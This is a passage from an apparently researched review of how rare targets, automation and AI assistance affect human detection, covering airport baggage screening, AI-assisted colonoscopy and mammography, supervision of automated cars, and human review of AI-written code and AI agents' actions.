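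Planted images may also look artificial. If a merged gun has odd edges, or appears to pass through the wall of a suitcase, screeners could learn to spot the editing. Their scores would then rise while they got no better at finding guns. The experiments with letters add to this concern, because they suggest that people look towards whatever features the planted targets share. Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could plant every kind of threat often enough to help. They think images of guns, knives and bombs might together prepare people for weapons in general, but no one has shown this yet.

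Finally, a looser criterion slows screening. In the signal detection example, raising the share of bags with a threat from 1% to 10% would lead the screener to catch 64% of threats instead of 28%, but also to stop 17 harmless bags in every thousand instead of one. A checkpoint that handles 10,000 bags a day would do about 160 more searches. An airport may find this acceptable, and probably should if the threats are bombs, but it would be harder to accept if each false alarm meant shutting down a chemical plant.

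Psychologists have found a simpler way to make threats seem common, which is to give false feedback. People miss fewer rare targets if the computer sometimes tells them they missed one in an image that had none. But Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report a target. A screener who received such feedback about a passenger's bag might also have to search it for something that was never there. With threat image projection, the screener at least learns the truth after each answer.

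### Training that improves recognition

Training can improve screeners' ability to recognise threats, whereas planting mainly changes what they expect. Most people know what a gun looks like but have never seen the wires, battery and explosive of a home-made bomb, let alone in an X-ray. Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues (2007), in *Computer-based training increases efficiency in x-ray image Interpretation by aviation security screeners*, consider regular computer training especially important for recognising such bombs. They also note that even a familiar object can be hard to recognise at an unusual angle.

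Adrian Schwaninger and Saskia Koller have studied training programs that show screeners many threats from many angles. In several of their group's studies, screeners who trained regularly became better at distinguishing prohibited items from harmless ones, whereas a short period in which weapons appear often seems mainly to make screeners more willing to report a threat.

Improving sensitivity helps a lot when threats are rare. If the screener in the earlier example raised d′ from 2.5 to 3.5, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would drop to 1.31. The screener would catch 67% of threats instead of 28% and still stop only about one harmless bag in a thousand. This increase in d′ is hypothetical, but changing the criterion alone could not achieve the same result, because reducing misses that way always increases false alarms.

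It is less clear how far such training transfers. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which sixteen young adults learned to find knives in X-rayed luggage. They became more efficient, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes. These volunteers had much less training than screeners who practice for months with a large image library, and their skill may not have transferred because they saw a narrower range of images. Still, the result is a good reason to test screeners on items that were not in their training.

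One possible solution is to teach people what harmless luggage looks like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, participants who practised on images without threats were more sensitive in the test than those who practised looking for threats. This may be because the contents of ordinary bags are far more predictable than the weapons someone might try to hide. The result is one of the few that bear on Bainbridge's worry about faults nobody has foreseen. A nuclear operator who has studied the normal behaviour of every gauge might likewise notice a drift that no instructor thought of simulating.

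### Pilots landing on the Moon

Marquez and Ramirez studied the effect of failure frequency outside image searching, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*. Ten pilots flew the last part of a lunar landing in a NASA simulator. Sometimes a thruster stuck on, making the craft pitch and roll, and sometimes the radar gave noisy readings of height and speed. All the pilots practised with failures in half of their landings. In the 32 test landings, five pilots had failures in 75% of landings and the other five in 25%. Each pilot flew half of the test landings by hand and half on autopilot.

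Pilots who experienced frequent failures correctly identified about 92% of them and raised false alarms in 14% of normal landings. In the article's text, the other group has a hit rate of 87.5% and a false alarm rate of 19%, but the table lists hit rates of 83% on autopilot and 78% by hand, which average about 80%. Flying by hand made no significant difference.

The two groups' criteria hardly differed (p = 0.84), although the luggage experiments suggest that the group with fewer failures would have a stricter one. That group may not have realised in 32 short landings that failures had become rarer than in practice. Pilots with frequent failures had higher sensitivity (p = 0.048), perhaps because they had dealt with 24 failures, compared with eight for the others, and had learned to recognise them better.

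With five pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift in criterion, and the difference in sensitivity was barely significant. The failures were also frequent, occurring every fourth landing. Marquez and Ramirez counted a hit only when the pilot named the right fault, so their scores combine detection with diagnosis. The autopilot itself never failed, and the pilots did not have to suspect it. The experiment supports testing pilots at low as well as high failure rates, as Marquez and Ramirez recommend, but it is weak evidence about why people miss rare failures.

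### Searching and waiting

Screeners are told to search each bag and must make a decision about it, while many supervisors of automated systems wait for something to happen and may go for hours without making a decision. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a related distinction between vigilance experiments, in which signals appear only briefly, and screening, in which the image remains until the viewer moves on. A screener can therefore look at a bag again, but a supervisor who looks away for ten seconds may miss the only sign of a fault.

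Rarity also affects detection when people monitor a scene continuously. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, people watched up to twenty disks fade and brighten, and had to notice when one stayed faint for too long. They missed a larger share of these events when the events were rarer. Some people also had to respond to a red circle that occasionally flashed on the screen, an idea borrowed from swimming pools. This narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and frequent events, but only because people missed more of the frequent ones. The red circle looked nothing like a faint disk, so it may have added work without showing people what to look for.

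Planting events that resemble the real ones may work better. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* describes an experiment in which people watched video from several simulated security cameras for two hours. Those whose video contained two threatening events missed about 45% of them, while those whose video contained 25, about one every five minutes, still missed about 25%. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as a person brandishing a knife. An employer who plants errors in an AI system's output for reviewers to find would be relying on a similar effect.

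## Doctors who read images with AI assistance

Like airport screeners, doctors who read scans or watch endoscope video search for something uncommon, and many now have AI that marks suspicious spots. If they come to depend on it, they may find fewer lesions when it is off and may overlook its mistakes when it is on. A doctor who detects lesions very well unaided could still neglect the parts of an image that the AI left unmarked, so a study of unaided detection is weak evidence of how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes, and vice versa.

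### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

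Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

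| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). With AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas no more often than they had without it a few months earlier.

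Detection dropped by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

### Other explanations for the fall

A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, and the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*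 that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, could have lowered detection.

However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. Screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by less than those figures suggest. The new patients are a more serious problem, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex would only partly correct for this, and the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

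The colonoscopies done with AI don't show whether the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become worse at finding them. Fewer adenomas would lower detection both with and without AI. If the doctors had become worse, the AI might have made up part of the loss. Both explanations fit the three rates in the table. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI that winter could have distinguished them, but the study didn't include one.

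Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Osmani doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Osmani's explanation is more plausible, because people in the engine-monitoring experiments became poor monitors within about 20 minutes. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI's marker may need a reminder to search rather than a course in recognising polyps.

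In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors with reliable AI may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a lesion. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure these other tasks, so it cannot show whether doctors improved at them. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and said researchers first needed to find out whether the effect was real.

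### Follow-up studies

The closest follow-up is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

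The six experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. By a rough calculation, a comparison of this size would detect a six-point fall nearly nine times out of ten. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely for these doctors. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

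Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any decline may therefore be temporary. The results may also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and people who get little from an aid may not rely on it enough to lose skill. The 5-millimetre threshold would also hide a decline limited to very small polyps.

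Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, provide some evidence against even a temporary decline. They installed AI in half of the examination rooms at one centre and compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not fall, and doctors who began with high detection rates improved there too. But ordinary learning over three years could have concealed a loss, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was experienced.

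Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors seem less likely, but they leave open whether doctors who still use AI on some days search less carefully on the days they work without it.

### Missing what the AI missed

In July 2026, Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues published an experiment that tested how well doctors catch an AI's errors while using it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

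For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. But when the AI flagged a harmless finding, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI, compared with 21% unaided.

These two changes are consistent with readers becoming less willing to report a cancer when the AI's output gave them little reason to. The AI attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. The readers also looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This small difference can hardly explain why they lost almost half their sensitivity, unless they cut back mainly on looking at the cancer itself. Some may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, much as the Berlin students looked at readings without taking them in.

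The AI session always came second, so readers may have become more cautious about reporting cancers for some reason other than the AI. Two-thirds of the cases contained cancer, whereas well under 1% of women have it at a routine screening. Readers who expect so much cancer should be unusually ready to report it. In real screening, the prevalence effect could make them worse at finding cancers the AI leaves unmarked.

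Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that these readers had considerable experience with mammography but little with AI. The experiment did not compare readers by experience, but two others did, using AI that gave false alarms or wrong ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne had 27 radiologists rate mammograms in 2023 with an AI that suggested the wrong category for 12 of 40 cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain artery scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked as containing an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the artery wall.

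| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| Most | 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

More experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in both experiments. But even the most experienced radiologists in Cologne gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the AI's advice was wrong. The brain-scan result is less certain because each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

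Experience may help because a doctor who knows what an aneurysm looks like can recognize that a marked spot isn't one. If so, unaided practice that preserves this knowledge should also protect against false alarms. It may help less with finding a cancer that nobody has marked. In an editorial on the Taib experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser similarly wrote that the experienced readers handled false marks well but made mistakes when marks were missing.

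### What researchers have tried

Hospitals could ask doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. Even after reading the X-rays themselves, then, people could still abandon correct answers, especially if they were students. These figures don't show how much worse people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first, and they describe immediate effects rather than a lasting habit.

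Doctors can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Anyone who tests a remedy should therefore record what doctors decide as well as what they see.

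Another remedy, which gives doctors no practice, is to have the AI withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. On cases where an AI was inaccurate, clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) were right 63% of the time on their own, 53% with the AI's answers and 62% when the AI withheld some of them. But withholding answers led clinicians to miss more disease, perhaps because they took a missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

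Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose sessions without AI for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial showing that unaided work restores detection, and none of the clinical studies that these letters and later papers discuss tested it as a remedy. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that if the effect proved genuine, strategies to counter it would still have to be developed.

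After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, far more than a hospital would be likely to schedule as practice. If the AI caused the decline in detection, even that much ordinary unaided work failed to prevent it. For practice sessions to help, doctors might need feedback on what they miss, or instructions to search differently when they work without AI.

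In the last phase of the Norwegian trial, doctors worked without AI for a long period, and by the end their detection was about the same as at the start of the trial. The researchers did not test anyone without AI during the middle phase, so it is unclear whether unaided work restored the doctors' detection or whether it had never declined.

Evidence on training doctors with examples of AI errors is just as limited. The Polish researchers cite a 2023 paper by Kunar and Watson, which found that telling people that detection software can make mistakes helped them find cancers. The paper tested a warning rather than practice, and in the Berlin experiments most students who had only been warned still missed the first silent fault. The strongest evidence for practising with an aid that fails comes from those students, who used a simulated life-support system, rather than from doctors. Simulator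 refreshers for doctors who use AI have also only been proposed so far.

A randomised trial in Larissa, Greece, may show whether people learn less when they train with AI, but its trainees will have no established skill to lose or recover. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2026), ten trainees will learn colonoscopy with or without AI and then swap, and the researchers will compare what the trainees find with what their supervisors find. The trial should finish in July 2027.

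### A trial that could answer the question

Medicine is a better place to test these remedies than a cockpit or a nuclear control room. Doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of colonoscopies, so researchers don't have to wait years for enough cases. A laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed, and later scans can confirm that a mammogram was normal. Hospitals can also switch the AI off for a day and score the results, as the Polish centres did.

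A trial could recruit doctors who have used AI for at least a year and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would keep the AI on. Another would switch it off one day a week and receive feedback on anything they missed. The third would keep it on but spend an hour a month reviewing recorded colonoscopies in which the AI misses some polyps and marks some harmless folds.

All the doctors would do 40 colonoscopies without AI before the training, 40 after six months of it, and 40 more six months after it ended. Choosing the days without AI at random would keep the patients comparable. On those days the AI could run with its display hidden, and experts could later check its marks and count the polyps the doctor missed. The hospital would have to contact patients whose missed polyps were found this way. This check would not find polyps that both the doctor and the AI missed, so another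 doctor would need to repeat the colonoscopy on some patients who agreed to it.

At each test, the researchers would also show doctors new recordings with wrong AI output and measure how well they catch the errors. Some errors should be of a kind not covered in the monthly sessions, because the Berlin students learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had encountered. The researchers would also count false alarms, in case the training only made doctors more willing to report a polyp.

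Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing studies. Detecting the difference between 22.4% and 28.4% with 80% power takes about 820 colonoscopies per group if every colonoscopy is independent. If doctors' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of six percentage points, the number rises to roughly 1,440, or 36 doctors in each group. Planners should be careful with this calculation, because Pedersen and colleagues allowed 688 colonoscopies per phase to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, about half the 1,370 or so given by the standard formula for comparing two independent groups.

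The researchers should also compare the first ten unaided colonoscopies in each test with the last ten. If doctors start badly but recover within a day or two, they had probably stopped searching rather than forgotten how, and a few unaided cases before an AI outage might be enough practice. If they are still missing polyps at the end of the 40 procedures, they would need longer practice with feedback.

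## People who supervise automated cars and AI agents

Drivers supervising automated cars have much less time to catch a failure than people checking the work of AI agents. A driver may have three seconds to react when a car fails to brake, while a programmer can spend an hour on a change that an AI agent has written, though dozens more may be waiting. Researchers have run controlled experiments on training drivers of automated cars, but these mostly measure how people respond to an alert. There is some evidence on how much of AI agents' work people review and how those people learn, but very little on how many errors they catch.

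### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether instructions and reminders keep drivers ready to intervene. The 106 participants, all Volvo Cars employees, sat at the wheel while their car drove itself around a test track behind another car. After 30 minutes of almost faultless driving, the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving participants about three seconds before they reached the obstacle.

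In the first experiment, 30 people received short instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The researchers prepared participants more thoroughly for the other two experiments, in which the car neither braked nor warned them, so they had to steer or brake to avoid a collision.

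| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Two-page manual on the driver's duties and the car's limits | To watch the road | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Half-hour class, with videos of situations the car could not handle | To watch the road | 7 of 30 |
| Third | The same class | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) hit the obstacle. Most participants in the third experiment had taken the class one day to two weeks earlier. The class had told them explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road.

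The reminders kept people's eyes on the road. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and the five drivers who hit the bag were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. Drivers who crashed often said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Eleven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. These drivers had noticed an obstacle but not an automation failure. Until the last moment, a car that will brake late looks much like one that won't brake at all.

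The article's abstract understates the role of inattention by saying that the drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.008). Some of those six may have looked back too late.

The experiments cannot show whether the class helped. In the first experiment the car always stopped by itself, so no group given only brief instructions faced a car that failed to brake. Drivers who had taken the class crashed slightly less often than those who had read the manual (27% against 31%), but with so few people, the true crash rate after the class could be anywhere from about 21 points higher to 30 points lower than after the manual. The results do show that clear instructions left more than a quarter of drivers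 unprepared. Similarly, a warning alone failed to prepare most of the Berlin students for their first missed alarm.

An earlier failure during the same drive did not seem to help either. Fifteen minutes into the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes after that, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. In the third experiment, which had no drift, eight of the 30 drivers who met the bag hit it. This comparison is rough because the two experiments also gave drivers different instructions. The result fits the Berlin finding that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have met. The drift may also have taught some drivers that the car would correct its own mistakes, because it returned to its lane after 8 to 18 seconds if they did nothing.

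Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and those who avoided the obstacle rated it at 3.8. In the air traffic control experiment described earlier, by contrast, higher trust was associated with better performance. But Victor and colleagues asked the drivers about trust after the event, when those who had failed to act had a reason to say they had relied on the car.

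The crash rate might be lower on a public road, because the test car had a safety driver on board and some participants said that hitting the object in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous. It might also be higher, because participants had used the automation for only half an hour, while an owner may have months of trouble-free driving before the first failure.

### Training drivers to take over

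Engineers classify driving automation by what it leaves to the driver. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals, so training concentrates on responding to that signal. Level 2 drivers also have to notice failures that the car does not signal.

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 48 new drivers, in three groups of sixteen, for a simulated Level 3 car. One group learned only how to use the system. The second also studied real crashes, the limits of the automation, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the second group's lessons and also practised taking over. All the drivers then drove while busy with another task until the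 car asked them to take control.

Both groups that had the extra lessons were quicker to look at the road and to take over than the group that learned only the basics (p < 0.0001 for each). The group that practised also steered more smoothly and spent less time in long glances away from the road. Those two results are less certain because their p-values were 0.03 and 0.04 and the study tested many measures. The findings suggest that lessons can speed up the response to an alert, and that practice improves manual control once the driver has responded. Trust in the automation did not differ between the groups, so the training apparently didn't work by making people more suspicious.

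In this experiment, the car detected when the driver needed to take over. A driver who has learned to put down a phone as soon as a takeover request sounds may be no better at noticing a failure when the car makes no request.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, came closer to testing silent failures. They ran two experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, each with 60 drivers. After training, drivers used lane-keeping, speed-control and Level 2 systems in a simulator and had to intervene in situations the systems could not handle reliably.

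In the first experiment, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and when they fail. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another learned about distraction, overtrust and keeping track of the road. In the second experiment, drivers learned from a video or in a real car, and either watched a demonstration or took an active part. Every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge, with feedback improving it most, but none significantly improved their decisions about switching the automation off where it would not work reliably.

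Every driver had some training, so these experiments cannot show how untrained drivers would have done. With 15 or 20 people in each group, they could also have missed a moderate difference between the methods. Still, drivers' knowledge and decisions did not improve together, and drivers in the Volvo experiments had also been told beforehand about the failure they encountered. Employers and carmakers should not treat a good quiz score about the automation as evidence that someone will intervene when it fails.

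Zhang and colleagues saw signs that training in a real car helped most in situations like those practised, while video training helped across a wider range. They call these findings inconclusive. If later experiments confirm them, instructors would have to choose between preparing drivers well for a few failures and less well for many.

In an experiment presented by DeGuzman (2019), sixteen drivers learned to identify predictable failures, which give warning signs, and then experienced both predictable and unpredictable ones. The unpredictable failures included mechanical faults and errors in the car's software. Drivers changed where they looked before the predictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. The training may have helped them use the warning signs, but every driver received it, so they might have noticed the same signs without it. The training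 could not help drivers anticipate a software error with no outward sign.

Drivers may benefit more from learning their responsibilities than from memorising a list of faults. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers trained on their own responsibility took over sooner than drivers trained on the system's limitations. Responsibility training could help with unforeseen failures, because a driver who feels responsible for everything does not need a complete list of faults. However, the class in the third Volvo experiment covered both responsibility and limitations, and 16 of its 60 participants still crashed.

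TU Dresden (2022) reported that fewer than one in ten papers on the subject dealt with system failures caused by an error, and described missing takeover prompts as a research gap. Researchers have since done more work on silent failures, in which the car doesn't prompt the driver to take over. But no published experiment appears to have trained drivers to detect these failures and tested the same drivers again months later. An airline or a nuclear plant would need that kind of evidence before deciding how often to repeat training.

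Private drivers have no set schedule for refresher training. Wang and colleagues report that there is no widely agreed standard for training people to use driving automation. They also report that China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems, and that North American licensing authorities recommend adding driving automation to driver education. A driver who takes a lesson when buying a car may not encounter a serious failure until years later, after many software updates.

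### Test drivers and remote operators

Test drivers employed to watch self-driving cars have a job much closer to a pilot's. California's testing rules have long required companies to train them and to give them practical experience of recovering from dangerous situations. This practice should help drivers take over, but only if they have noticed the danger.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. The operator at the wheel had been looking at her phone and looked up too late. The board criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. After the crash, it went back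 to two and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

These measures target wandering attention, and a second person in the car might also notice a fault that the driver misses. But in the Volvo experiments, many drivers failed to act even though reminders kept their eyes on the road. A company could find out whether its test drivers have the same problem by having cars on a closed track occasionally fail to brake for a soft obstacle, without telling the driver which drive will include the failure. It would also have to count how often drivers intervene when the car was about to brake correctly, because a driver who brakes at every obstacle will pass the test but may make the car impossible to evaluate.

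Remote operators usually respond to requests from the car instead of watching it for mistakes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its cars can contact remote staff for help in confusing situations, such as a closed road. The staff respond, and the car continues to drive itself. A person therefore becomes involved only after the car has detected a problem. If the software misreads a situation without registering any uncertainty, it sends no request, and nobody catches the mistake. Training remote staff to answer quickly and correctly is useful, but it does not restore the supervision that a driver in the car was supposed to provide.

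### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Programmers who check AI-written code need to understand it well enough to spot errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire that understanding when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could ask an AI assistant that could produce complete, correct solutions, and the other half worked without one.

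Immediately afterwards, all of them took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the unaided group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research was done. (The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3). The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but this was not statistically significant.

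The gap was widest on debugging questions, where people had to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unaided programmers ran into more errors while they worked and had to solve them. They had not originally planned to compare types of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result. But it suggests that unaided work teaches something a reviewer needs, just as steering taught people to recognise faults that they did not learn to recognise by watching.

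Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved their errors themselves averaged 65%, close to the unaided group. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been more interested or more able to begin with. Employers could test whether the approach itself matters by assigning some new programmers to ask only for explanations, then comparing what they and other new programmers know a few months later.

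The experiment measured what people learned about an unfamiliar library within an hour. Participants were not asked to catch an AI's mistakes, and the results cannot show whether experienced programmers lose an established skill or recover it through practice. The assistant was a chatbot, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that answered questions in a side window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that write code without needing careful questions. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

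### Twice as much code for each reviewer

Skilled reviewers cannot catch errors in code they are not asked to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it is added to the product.

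By the end of the study, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
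| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly ninefold. More practice at finding errors would not affect those pull requests, because no person reviewed them.

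An approval without comment does not prove that the reviewer was careless, since correct code may need no comment. Reviewers also treated AI-written code with at least as much care as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review. But the company had less attention available for each pull request. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

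The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure omits errors that reviewers missed and no user has yet reported, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The company was also unusually keen on AI and placed no limits on its use, so review may have changed less elsewhere.

He and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers caught, and few studies have. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared how well people and AI models found them. The models caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. This shows that planting bugs in AI-written code is practical, but the researchers used the bugs to train and test the AI reviewers. They did not test whether people who met planted bugs became better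 at finding others.

Automated review could also affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 experts reviewed programs, starting with or without an AI-written review. Those who had one focused on the places it mentioned, and found a larger number of minor problems than the others, but not of serious ones. Doctors similarly found fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. At a company where AI reviews 84% of changes before or alongside a person, human oversight matters for the errors the AI missed.

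No published study appears to have tested whether people who supervise AI agents catch more errors after training with planted errors, feedback or unaided work. The evidence for any of these remedies comes from experiments in other jobs.

### What planted errors could achieve

An employer could plant errors in an AI agent's work, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Suppose an agent proposes actions such as sending an email, paying an invoice or changing a customer's record, and a reviewer must approve each one. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the scheme.

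The reviewer sees 200 actions a day, and one in 5,000 contains a real error, so a real error appears on average once every 25 working days. If the software plants four errors a day, the share of actions that contain an error rises from 0.02% to about 2%. This adds only 2% to the reviewer's work, but the reviewer sees errors about a hundred times as often.

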